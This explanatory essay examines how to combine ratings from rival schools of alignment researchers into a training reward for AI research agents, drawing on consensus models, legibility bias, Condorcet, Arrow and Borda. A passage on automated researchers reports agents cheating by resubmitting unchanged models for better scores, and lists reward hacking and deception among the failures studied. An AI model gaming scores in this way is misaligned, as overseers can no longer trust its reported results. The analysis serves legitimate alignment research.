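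At least one recent version of the method, in *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026), ignores the sign when measuring how well a person represents a culture. Among the ten raters, the conceptual researchers would score about 0.9 out of 1 for representing a consensus they mostly oppose. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) offers a test that does not rely on the ratio between factors. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) describes and builds on a later model that allows for several answer keys and has separate terms for each person's leniency and use of the scale.

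Even raters who declare the same school may lack a common standard. TASTE's empirical researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons before discussion, or only 0.06 after correcting for guessing. Romney and colleagues suspected that their model fails when the average correlation between people falls much below 0.3, and the average for the hot-and-cold answers was 0.13.

### What surveys and experiments have found

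Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found two clusters of beliefs, which Field describes as people who see AI as a controllable tool and people who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Field linked two beliefs when the correlation between the answers was at least 0.25 and statistically significant, but didn't sort the respondents themselves into groups. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so plenty of respondents could hold a mixture of both views.

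Answers in that survey did differ by declared occupation. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers rated their agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks at 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But safety researchers were only 9.3% of respondents, about ten people at most, and most of them came from a single fellowship. That is too few people to find schools within alignment research.

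Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers from more than 20 organisations for AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research. Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least about theoretical work. The survey took its categories from an earlier edition of the *Shallow review* rather than from patterns in the answers. A lukewarm average for theory could mean that everyone is lukewarm, or that a few people love it and the rest don't. Berg and colleagues published the anonymised answers, so anyone could check which is true.

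Personality and moral values also predicted researchers' views better than chance. People who discounted the future more heavily were slightly keener on theory, with a correlation of 0.19. The study was exploratory, with many possible comparisons, so that link may be a fluke. Still, a group of raters found from their ratings might share a temperament more than a theory of alignment.

Ratings of arguments allow a more direct test of declared groups. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) compares experts, novices and online workers who judged the same 304 arguments. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on overall quality was 0.44 among experts, 0.23 among novices and 0.13 when the two groups were combined. Expertise clearly affected the ratings, but the novices agreed too little with each other to be treated as a group with a common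 view.

AI judges can also show latent differences. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has language models judge one another's answers against a written set of values. It fits a "judge lens" for what each judge pays attention to and a "disposition" for each model being judged, then multiplies the two much as the factor model multiplies positions. When one model judged kindness while playing each of 20 historical figures, the lenses fell along a line from secular figures, such as Richard Feynman, to religious ones, such as Pope Francis.

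Nobody had told the method to look for religion, but the prompts had created the differences, so the experiment is better evidence that the method can find groups than that groups exist among human experts. AI models would also be risky substitutes for those experts. Pothugunta and Lalor compared ten models with people in ten countries on 12 subjects. In the more ethnically diverse countries, the models' answers showed a stronger consensus than people's on ten of the 12 subjects.

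The clearest latent groups appeared in a much larger pool of raters. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) analyses 34.6 million ratings that 406,181 people gave to notes adding context to social media posts, an average of about 85 ratings each. The distribution of similarity between pairs of raters had two peaks, which suggests distinct groups.

### How far a small pool can go

A pool of ten alignment researchers will produce much weaker evidence. If two raters score the same 20 outputs, the correlation between their ratings has a standard error of about 1/√(20 − 3), or 0.24. Two raters whose judgments are unrelated would show a correlation beyond ±0.44 about one time in 20. Ten raters form 45 pairs, so about two pairs would look like allies or opponents by chance.

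Using about 70 shared outputs would halve the error. At TASTE's pace of ten minutes per rating, including discussion, that would take each rater around 12 hours. But only adding more formal raters can show whether the one formal rater represents a school or just has unusual taste.

A reliable cluster of raters may still have little to do with theories of alignment. Senior researchers might mark down ideas they have seen before, whichever school they belong to, and people who work on deception might favour plans about deception. To check, a developer could compare the clusters with raters' seniority and subject as well as their declared schools, then test whether the clusters predict scores on new topics.

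Finding the schools also depends on which outputs are rated. If every output resembled D, which all three schools score 6 or 7, no method could tell the schools apart. TASTE's proposals were all empirical, so even a mixed panel might have looked more united than it was.

### How many schools to count

When each school gets equal weight, splitting the empirical school in two moves output A from last place to second. Merging the conceptual and formal schools does the same, as the table for the ten-rater example shows.

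| Groups | A | B | C | D | Rank of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two: empirical; conceptual and formal together | 5.63 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 6.88 | second |
| Three: empirical; conceptual; formal | 4.67 | 5.33 | 6.00 | 6.67 | last |
| Four: AI control; interpretability; conceptual; formal | 5.75 | 4.50 | 5.50 | 6.75 | second |

D gets the highest reward with two, three or four groups. If no output appealed to all the schools as D does, the highest reward would go to A with two groups, C with three and A with four.

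Inferring schools from the ratings gives some protection against arbitrary splits. If control and interpretability researchers give the same scores, a mixture model has no basis for separating them, even if they call themselves different schools. But real subgroups would differ at least slightly, and with enough ratings the model could detect very small differences. Choosing the number of groups that best predicts new ratings would therefore tend to produce more groups as the data grew. Giving each group equal weight would then shift power towards whichever school had split the most.

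Weighting groups by their number of raters would remove this effect, because two halves of a school would have the same total weight as the whole. It would also remove the extra protection that equal weights give small schools. A developer who wants to keep that protection has to decide how different two groups must be before each gets its own share of the weight.

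## Why ratings may favour research that is easy to check

Ratings may reward some kinds of research unfairly even when every school has equal weight. Research is legible if an outsider can quickly check whether it succeeded, for instance by a benchmark score. Legibility bias occurs when a rating process rewards legible research more than the raters' own opinion of its value would justify. A majority of empirical raters would also raise the reward for benchmark work, but legibility bias can arise in a balanced pool where nobody prefers benchmarks.

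Raters may be more confident in their scores for work that is easy to check, agree on those scores more often and score more of this work in an hour. In the ten-rater example, anyone can rerun the benchmark behind output A. A rater judging output B, the argument that a whole class of methods will fail, has to follow each step and look for cases the argument doesn't cover.

The evidence on confidence and agreement is mixed. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three AI models judging research plans agreed most consistently in machine learning and less consistently elsewhere. The human panels behind TASTE and LMCA fit this pattern less well, since LMCA's conceptual raters ended up closer together than TASTE's empirical ones, though the comparison is loose because the two projects measured agreement differently. Even a proposal for an experiment has no results yet, so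 raters have little to check. Legibility bias is probably strongest when the policy submits finished experiments and weakest when it submits plans.

The difference in speed is clearer. Baig and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for 15 proposals before discussion, or six minutes each. A reader of their announcement doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. A program can score a benchmark method without using any of a rater's time.

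### How filtering turns confidence into reward

Suppose ten raters from a balanced pool score every output. With unlimited ratings, an excellent output of either kind would average 9 and a poor one 1, and outputs as a whole would average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. A single rating is typically off by one point for a benchmark method and by three for a conceptual argument. The best estimate from k ratings lies, on average, at

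5 + (long-run score − 5) × 4k / (4k + e²)

where e is the typical error of one rating. The fewer and noisier the ratings, the closer the estimate stays to 5. A reward model with limited data behaves in roughly this way.

Now suppose the developer keeps only ratings given with strong confidence. This leaves five for each method and one for each argument.

| Output | Estimate from all ten ratings | Estimate from confident ratings only |
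|---|---|---|
| Excellent benchmark method | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Excellent conceptual argument | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| Poor conceptual argument | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Poor benchmark method | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Although no rater has changed their mind, the filter takes two points off the excellent argument and adds two to the poor one. A capable policy would therefore score highest by writing benchmark methods, and a weak one by writing arguments.

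Real filters can be this severe. The one in TASTE kept 65 of 353 preferences. The gap would be smaller if confident ratings were more accurate, but confidence may be a poor guide to accuracy. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), people rated how fully AI systems had completed tasks. High-confidence ratings came closest to the benchmark scores, but low-confidence ratings were slightly more accurate than medium-confidence ones. The sample was too small to be sure of any of these differences.

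Developers have good reasons to use such methods. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small model to answer medical questions, with two AI judges supplying the reward. Averaging the judges' scores produced a model that scored 0.307 on a medical benchmark, worse than training with the better judge alone (0.338). Excluding the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the result to 0.347. In other runs with a different pair of judges, Liu and colleagues also weighted each judge by

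confidence = 1 / (1 + variance)

where the variance measures how widely the judge spreads its probability over the possible ratings. This did not help by itself, but combining it with the exclusion rule gave their best result, 0.364.

The same weighting could undo a balance between rival schools. Suppose the three schools in the ten-rater example start with equal weight, but empirical raters are certain of their scores (weight 1) and the other raters' scores have a variance of 1 (weight ½). The empirical school then has half of the total weight instead of a third, so output A's score rises from 4.67 to 5.75 and output B's falls from 5.33 to 4.50.

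The exclusion rule drops an output if the gap between its highest and lowest scores, divided by the length of the scale, exceeds a threshold, which was 0.3 in the medical runs. Dropped outputs receive their group's average reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. In the ten-rater example, the rule would drop A, B and C and keep only D, because the schools disagree about the benchmark method as much as they do about the argument. Legibility bias would appear if raters came to agree about methods like A but not about arguments like B.

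Experts can also disagree most where mistakes matter most. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mental health experts judging AI responses disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Keeping only the responses they agreed on would have removed many of those cases from the training data.

### Whether the field already does too much legible work

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back an AI system until the problem looks solved. They may release a system that still has illegible problems because they don't recognise those problems. Solving a legible problem therefore removes an obstacle to release and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones, so Dai thinks this work may do more harm than good. Dai also thinks that making an illegible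 problem legible would be almost as valuable as solving it. Dai's examples in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* include the philosophical competence that AI systems would need to assist safety research.

A problem can be legible in Dai's sense even if research on it is hard to check. For example, leaders can understand that an AI might deceive its supervisors, but no quick test shows whether a remedy would work on a very capable system.

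Dai's argument depends on leaders waiting, and several readers doubt that they would. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. If leaders don't wait, solving a legible problem makes the released system safer without hastening its release. Dai also considers a reply based on Paul Christiano's views, that work on current models may build the knowledge needed for less legible problems. Dai responds by asking whether working on even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable.

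In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) describes how selection can push researchers towards easy problems. In his example, Alice spends months on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for governance work. Bob studies debate between AIs, produces small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. It is hard to measure how much either of them helps humanity survive, so visible results determine who stays.

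Reinforcement learning could apply this selection much faster. If the policy makes eight attempts at a task and the two that tackle the hardest part produce no results, those two will probably score below the group's average, and the next update would then make such attempts less likely.

Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones under this model, but assumes that most of the field has chosen badly. A later reviewer called much of that choice "correct prioritization by tractability". Leo Gao, replying to Wentworth, drew a comparison with critics who long insisted that neural networks learned only the surface of language, a view that became harder to defend as the networks improved. Wentworth answered that the most popular alignment work isn't general enough to stay relevant once researchers solve the rest of the problem, but said interpretability might succeed with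 about ten times as much time.

Gao also recalled that many academics disliked GPT-2 and that a paper on scaling laws went almost unnoticed. The scaling laws were very easy to check because they predicted a model's measured error from its size and training. Experts can therefore undervalue work that is easy to check, perhaps because it seems unoriginal. A panel that values novelty might offset some of the bias towards such work.

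Nobody has a good count of how much illegible work exists. According to *Methodology*, Arb Research tried to include it in the *Shallow review* but generally failed, so the review may make the field look more legible than it is. A developer who recruited raters from the review's lists would probably miss some of the people best able to judge the work it omits.

### Why illegible work can hide errors

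Raters may also be right to favour work that people can check. Other researchers can repeat an experiment and expose a mistake, while a flaw in an argument may go unnoticed for years. One reply to Wentworth quotes Conor Leahy's view that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish fuzzy tasks that people judge well from those they judge badly. People can tell whether a picture contains a bus, for example, even if they can't specify exactly how. In hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgment errs systematically. For instance, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led the field to abandon the idea.

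Training an AI for reviewers' approval leaves errors that are harder to find on average. Suppose its research contains 80 conspicuous errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the conspicuous errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74 in all. If training eliminates only the errors they catch, eight conspicuous and 18 subtle ones remain. The research now has far fewer errors, but reviewers would catch only about nine of the 26 that are left, or 35%. Bowkis and colleagues think that continued training could also make the errors themselves harder to spot.

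Raters may miss some errors because no human would make them. An AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model under study. Studies can also share errors. Ten papers may each provide evidence that a new model is safe, but if all ten rely on the same unproved assumption, together they provide much less evidence than ten independent results.

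A reward that favours checkable work might therefore be a sensible precaution. But it only postpones the difficulty, because judging what a benchmark result implies about a more capable AI is also hard to supervise.

Carlsmith proposes automating the checkable research first, then using a great deal of it to help automate conceptual research safely. Legibility bias would do little harm at the first stage if developers corrected it before the second. But in Ye and Benton's experiment, further training made the policy's outputs lose their variety, so a policy trained for a long time on benchmark work might rarely produce conceptual research for raters to reward.

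### What AI researchers can already do

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents working on ten failures that benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results and repeated the process, trying 1,601 methods in all.

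Chen and colleagues scored each method mainly by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve results on even one benchmark. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for flattery to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the real goal). For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

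Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The contest favoured the AI because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a fairer comparison, 30 new AI runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs without one.

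Even these easy-to-check results depended on what the benchmarks could detect. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability, but the winning methods lowered instruction-following scores on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These drops were all small enough to pass the general ability test. They also found cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

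The first agendas that AI systems automate are therefore likely to be those with a score to improve, such as iterative alignment. *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic's report on an earlier study, likewise concerned weak-to-strong supervision, where progress can be measured numerically. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark. Research that is easy to check could advance much faster than other work even if raters were unbiased, because it needs so few of them.

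### Possible corrections

A developer could compare each output only with others of the same type. In the filtering example, an excellent argument scores 6.2 and a poor one scores 3.8, and the group-based update turns these scores into +1 and −1. An excellent benchmark method scores 8.8 and a poor one scores 1.2, but the update turns these into +1 and −1 too, so work that is easy to check loses its advantage.

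Standardising ratings within each type of research has three drawbacks. The reward no longer indicates which type is more valuable, so the developer has to decide how much of each to request. Ratings of arguments have a small spread, and dividing by it magnifies their errors. Someone also has to sort the outputs by type, which is difficult when an output may belong to two types, such as an experiment designed to test a conceptual claim.

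Restricting comparisons also leaves fewer clear judgments. Among the ratings in TASTE made with strong confidence after discussion, Baig and colleagues had only 19 pairs of proposals for the same question with scores at least two points apart, compared with 147 pairs from different questions. Grouping by type would exclude fewer comparisons than grouping by question, but still many.

Developers could instead collect more ratings of work that is hard to check. With the typical errors assumed above, it takes nine ratings of an argument to match the precision of one rating of a benchmark method. If each argument also takes twice as long to read, the same precision takes 18 times as many hours. Developers could free some of that time by using programs to score benchmark work.

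Raters' confidence can guide where those hours go without determining how much each rating counts. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tentatively recommends reviewing every rating that the rater did not mark as high-confidence. In alignment research, getting a second opinion on those outputs would keep the difficult cases that a filter discards, but it would not correct errors that raters share and feel sure about.

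## Whether a rating is a judgment of fact or a preference

Calling a rating an error assumes that the question had a right answer. Alignment raters score some questions that do, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion, and others that may not, such as how far to favour important problems over tractable ones. Judgment aggregation combines opinions on a question that has a correct answer, while preference aggregation combines what people want when no answer is correct independently of their preferences.

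*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) describes two views of voting. If votes are noisy estimates of which option is really better, the best rule picks the answer most likely to have produced those votes, so the choice of rule depends on the kinds of mistakes voters make. If votes express what people want, there is nothing to estimate, and voting is a way to find a compromise.

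In the ten-rater example, output A gets six 9s, one 3 and three 2s. How to combine these scores depends on whether they are judgments of fact or preferences. If all ten raters are estimating the same fact, and are usually about right but occasionally far off, the median of 9 is a sensible estimate because the four low scores are probably mistakes and don't pull it down. But if the low scores come from people who want something different from research, a reward of 9 ignores what those four want. A fair compromise would have to count their aims, for instance by using the mean of 6.3.

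### Three roles for raters

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three reasons a developer might follow raters' judgments. In the extension role, raters apply the developer's own views to more cases than the developer has time for. In the evidence role, they help the developer learn either a fact or what a community believes or prefers. In the authority role, they have a right to decide because of whom they represent, even if the developer thinks they are wrong.

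| Role | Whom to choose | What disagreement means | When the developer disagrees with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | people who judge as the developer would | noise | the developer can overrule them |
| Evidence about a fact | people with relevant knowledge | noise around the right answer | the developer should take their view into account |
| Authority | a random or representative group | real differences to settle fairly | the developer should normally comply |

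All three roles appear in existing work. The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff for hiring raters. Anthropic researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this approach as evidence. In a method called jury learning, the developer chooses which groups should decide and in what proportions, which Coyne reads as authority.

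If a developer recruits conceptual researchers for their independent judgment and then removes those who disagree with the in-house team, the remaining ratings are a poor guide to what conceptual researchers think. If the developer asks only a vague question such as "How good is this research?", one rater may estimate whether the research is correct, another may express personal priorities, and a third may guess what the developer wants. Coyne also warns that developers can shift responsibility by presenting their own choices as the raters'. For example, a company could say that experts had set its AI's research agenda even though it had picked those experts because they shared its views.

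Evidence best describes most of what alignment raters provide, since a developer who could already judge the research would hardly need them. TASTE comes closer to extension, because it asked its raters to grade as mentors on a particular fellowship would. Authority fits less well. On Coyne's account, raters gain authority by being a random or representative sample of the population, and by the developer's consent. Alignment researchers are not such a sample, so a school has no right to a share of the reward just because it exists. The public may have a better claim to decide how much risk from AI is acceptable.

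A developer's reason for including rival schools also depends on the raters' role. If raters serve as sources of evidence, rival schools are useful if they make different mistakes. If raters serve as authorities, the reason to include rival schools would be that each deserves a fair say, even if adding them made the ratings no more accurate.

### Three questions inside one score

A single score for output A, the benchmark method, combines the answers to at least three questions. The first is whether the result is correct, meaning that the method lowered the model's deception score and did so for the reason given. Another researcher can check this by rerunning the experiment. The second is relevance, or whether the method would still work on a much more capable system. This also has a correct answer, but nobody can check it yet. The third is how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty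 against one another.

The disagreements in TASTE concerned both fact and preference. Of these, 23% were due mainly to different empirical expectations and 21% to different ways of weighing criteria. Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions and choosing raters, instructions and an aggregation method to suit each one.

Weights can also rest on facts, which blurs the line between fact and preference. If two researchers want only to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, the right weight on tractability depends on which kind of project is more likely to reduce it. If they disagree about that weight, they disagree partly about which projects would work. Other differences in weights come purely from preferences, such as how much to care about present harms compared with human extinction, or whether to prefer a small chance of a big success to a safe but modest gain. Raters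 could explain their weights, which would help a developer tell factual disagreements from differences in preference.

### When more raters help

For questions of fact, the classic case for asking many people is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of raters, n, answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with the same probability p, which is above one half but below one, and one rater's mistakes have no connection with another's. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, give the chance that the majority is right as

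P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. With more than one rater, this chance is always higher than p, and it approaches certainty as n grows. Nine raters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 73% of the time.

Now suppose the nine come from three schools, three from each, and members of a school always give the same answer. The nine votes then amount to three, and the majority is right only about 65% of the time. In the ten-rater pool, the six empirical researchers are a majority by themselves, so if they always agree, the pool is right only as often as one of them, or 60% of the time.

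The theorem also implies that if independent raters are each wrong more often than right, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgment to be systematically wrong on some alignment questions, and on those a larger pool would make the majority more likely to be wrong.

Raters from different schools can make the same mistakes. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's theorem assumes that, once the facts are fixed, nothing else influences all the votes in common. On many expert panels, everyone relies on the same evidence, which may be misleading. Alignment researchers of every school study, or read about, the same present-day models. If those models are a poor guide to later ones, asking more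 researchers won't reveal it.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) see a fundamental tension between competence and independence. For example, a training programme in alignment research can make people better raters while teaching them all the same blind spots.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much information shared errors remove. Suppose n raters estimate a quantity, their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

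σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Independent raters would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.7 independent raters. A hundred are equivalent to about 3.3, so the extra 90 add little more than half a rater. The effective number stays below 1 divided by the correlation, however many raters are added. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile, although agreement between experts varies a lot from field to field. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. If their errors were that closely correlated, ten managers would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

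Recruiting from rival schools can help much more than recruiting more people. Suppose raters' errors have a correlation of 0.3 within a school and none between schools. Five raters from each of two schools are then equivalent to about 4.5 independent raters, compared with 2.7 for ten from one school. This argument for a mixed pool does not depend on fairness, but it assumes that both schools are equally accurate. Zero correlation is also optimistic for people who read much of the same evidence.

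The formula uses the correlation between raters' errors, which can't be determined from ratings alone. Two raters may agree because both are right or because both made the same mistake. To tell which, a developer needs some questions whose answers eventually become known. Assuming a convenient pattern of errors can't replace those answers, because Conitzer and Sandholm prove that if votes need not be independent, any voting rule gives the best estimate under some pattern of errors.

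### When researchers agree on the facts but not the weights

In 1977, the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn named five criteria that scientists share for judging theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that these criteria don't determine which theory to choose. They can be ambiguous. For example, Copernicus's astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's in that it used more economical mathematics, but calculating a planet's position took as much work in both. Scientists can also weigh the criteria differently without being irrational.

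Two alignment researchers can also agree on every fact and still rank two outputs differently. Suppose both give output A 4 for importance and 9 for tractability, and give output B, the argument that a class of methods will fail, 9 for importance and 3 for tractability. If one researcher counts importance twice when averaging the scores, B ranks higher, 7.0 to 5.7. If the other counts tractability twice, A ranks higher, 7.3 to 5.0. More evidence about A and B would not settle the disagreement, and neither would more raters.

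Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, asks whether there is any acceptable way to combine such criteria. He treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories, then applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. For research projects, Arrow's conditions would be:

- The method works however the criteria rank the projects.
- A project that beats another on every criterion ranks above it overall.
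- The order of two projects depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always gets its way.

Arrow proved that no method that uses only rankings can meet all four conditions when there are at least three options. For example, majority voting among criteria can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | X | Y | Z |
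| Tractability | Y | Z | X |
| Novelty | Z | X | Y |

Project X beats Y on two criteria, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so there is no overall order. A researcher who used only rankings would face this problem even without considering anyone else's opinion.

Okasha prefers to avoid Arrow's impossibility result as the economist Amartya Sen did, by letting the method use more than rankings. If a developer can say how many points of tractability are worth one point of importance, a weighted average meets all of Arrow's conditions. Multiplying the scores requires a true zero on each scale but no common unit, because doubling every importance score leaves the order unchanged. One of Okasha's examples is Bayesian reasoning, which multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true.

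This escape brings back Kuhn's problem, because many different weightings now pass the test. Okasha's argument therefore shows that raters should give scores on each criterion, not only rankings, but it doesn't determine which weights the developer should use.

Michael Morreau and Jacob Stegenga both challenged Okasha. Morreau argued that the theorem doesn't apply, because some criteria can rank a given set of theories in only one way. If one theory is simpler than another, it is necessarily simpler, so a method for choosing between them needn't handle the reverse ranking. Stegenga thought the theorem was a real threat, and that scientists can rarely compare criteria in the way Sen's solution requires. In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha largely accepts Morreau's point but replies that versions of the theorem still hold when fewer rankings are possible. He agrees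 with Stegenga that Sen's solution works only in some cases.

Ratings of research seem to be a favourable case because raters routinely give scores, but they may not mean the same thing by a 7 for novelty as by a 7 for importance. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes grading theories on every criterion in the same verbal terms, which might make such scores easier to compare.

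Someone still has to set the weights. Coyne thinks that when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard exists, extension or authority can be appropriate, but evidence cannot. A developer could therefore choose the weights and take responsibility for them, or hand the choice to a representative body. It does neither if it lets the makeup of the rater pool determine the weights.

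### Combining the parts into one reward

Splitting a rating into parts creates a problem that legal scholars call the doctrinal paradox. Suppose three raters each judge whether a result is correct and whether it is relevant to advanced AI, and would reward it only if it is both.

| | Correct? | Relevant? | Reward it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
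| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority of raters accepts each premise, but only one rater in three would reward the result. A developer would therefore reward it if they combined the raters' judgments of the premises, but not if they combined the raters' conclusions.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that this problem is not limited to majority voting. If a rule accepts every consistent set of opinions, treats all raters alike and decides every question in the same way, it will sometimes leave linked questions such as these undecided or give conflicting verdicts on them. Pooling the premises avoids this because raters decide only the premises, and the conclusion is then deduced from them.

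Averaging reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. In the table, two-thirds of raters think the result is correct and two-thirds think it is relevant, so multiplying the averages gives a reward of 0.44. Averaging the raters' conclusions gives 0.33. If one rater finds a second result both correct and relevant, and the other two find it neither, the average conclusion is still 0.33, but multiplying the averages gives only 0.11. Averaging conclusions hides this difference, which arises because the two raters who rejected the first result each still thought it was either correct or relevant.

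Bovens and Rabinowicz compare how often the two methods reach the truth. Their formulas give the following results for independent raters who are right 60% of the time on each premise.

| | 3 raters, premises | 3 raters, conclusions | 101 raters, premises | 101 raters, conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards a result that is correct and relevant | 42% | 30% | 96% | under 1% |
| Rewards a result that fails on one premise | 23% | 15% | 2% | under 1% |

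Pooling conclusions fails so badly in the large group because each rater has only a 36% chance of recognising both merits of a good result. Most raters therefore reject it, and adding raters makes a majority for rejection almost certain. With three raters, pooling conclusions can do slightly better overall than pooling premises. If half of all results are correct and half are relevant, independently of each other, pooling conclusions gives the right verdict 73% of the time and pooling premises 71%. Pooling conclusions does better here because it rejects more bad results, though often for the wrong reasons.

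Raters in real pools share errors, so 101 alignment researchers would behave more like a handful of independent ones, and the advantage of pooling premises would be smaller. Still, training an AI to do research requires rewarding good work, and a method that rejects nearly everything gives the AI little to learn from. Pooling premises also lets a developer see why an output scored well and dispute the reason.

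Pooling the raters' answers on correctness and relevance separately can give them a reason to misreport their views. Rater 2, who thinks the result is irrelevant, can block the reward by dishonestly marking it incorrect as well. Pooling conclusions gives no such incentive, because rater 2 can do no more to block the reward than honestly answer "no". Rivalry between schools would make misreporting more tempting.

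The outcome can also depend on whether the developer asks raters one question or splits it into parts. Suppose a result is relevant if advanced systems will resemble today's, or if the method would work on any system. Four of ten raters believe only the first of these, four believe only the second, and two believe neither. Eight raters therefore think the result is relevant, but each reason is rejected by six votes to four, so a developer who combined the votes on each reason would conclude that the result is irrelevant.

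Raters also won't all agree on what counts as a premise. List and Pettit note that one person's conclusion can be another's premise. An empirical researcher might conclude from a successful experiment that a method will help with advanced AI. A conceptual researcher who is sure that no method of that kind can work may instead conclude that something must be wrong with the experiment. Even if that researcher is asked to rate correctness separately from relevance, their view of the method will still affect their correctness rating, so the developer may need to have people rate correctness without knowing which larger claim the experiment is meant to support.

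## What a single pooled reward does with disagreement

Developers rarely choose explicitly how to combine ratings. When they fit one reward model to all the raters' comparisons, the fitting process determines how disagreements are resolved. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats this step as an election, with raters as voters and outputs as candidates. Under ideal conditions, the election follows a voting rule known as the Borda count.

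### Why the reward follows the Borda score

In a Borda election with four candidates, each voter gives three points to their favourite, two to the next, one to the third and none to the last. The ten raters' scores produce these totals:

| Output | Empirical (6 raters) | Conceptual (3) | Formal (1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: experiment on a disputed prediction | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| A: benchmark method | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
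| C: theorem | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| B: argument against a class of methods | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

Each of the ten raters compares an output with three others, so dividing the output's total by 30 gives its Borda score. This score is the probability that a random rater prefers the output to a random alternative, which is 67% for D and 60% for A.

The theorem is that a Bradley-Terry reward, if it can take any value for each output, ranks outputs in the order of their Borda scores. To see why, let P(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z, and let s(x) be the Bradley-Terry function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Training looks for the rewards that minimise

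−(average over random pairs y, z of P(y, z) × log s(r(y) − r(z)))

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each output's reward is zero. For output y, this gives

average over z of s(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z)

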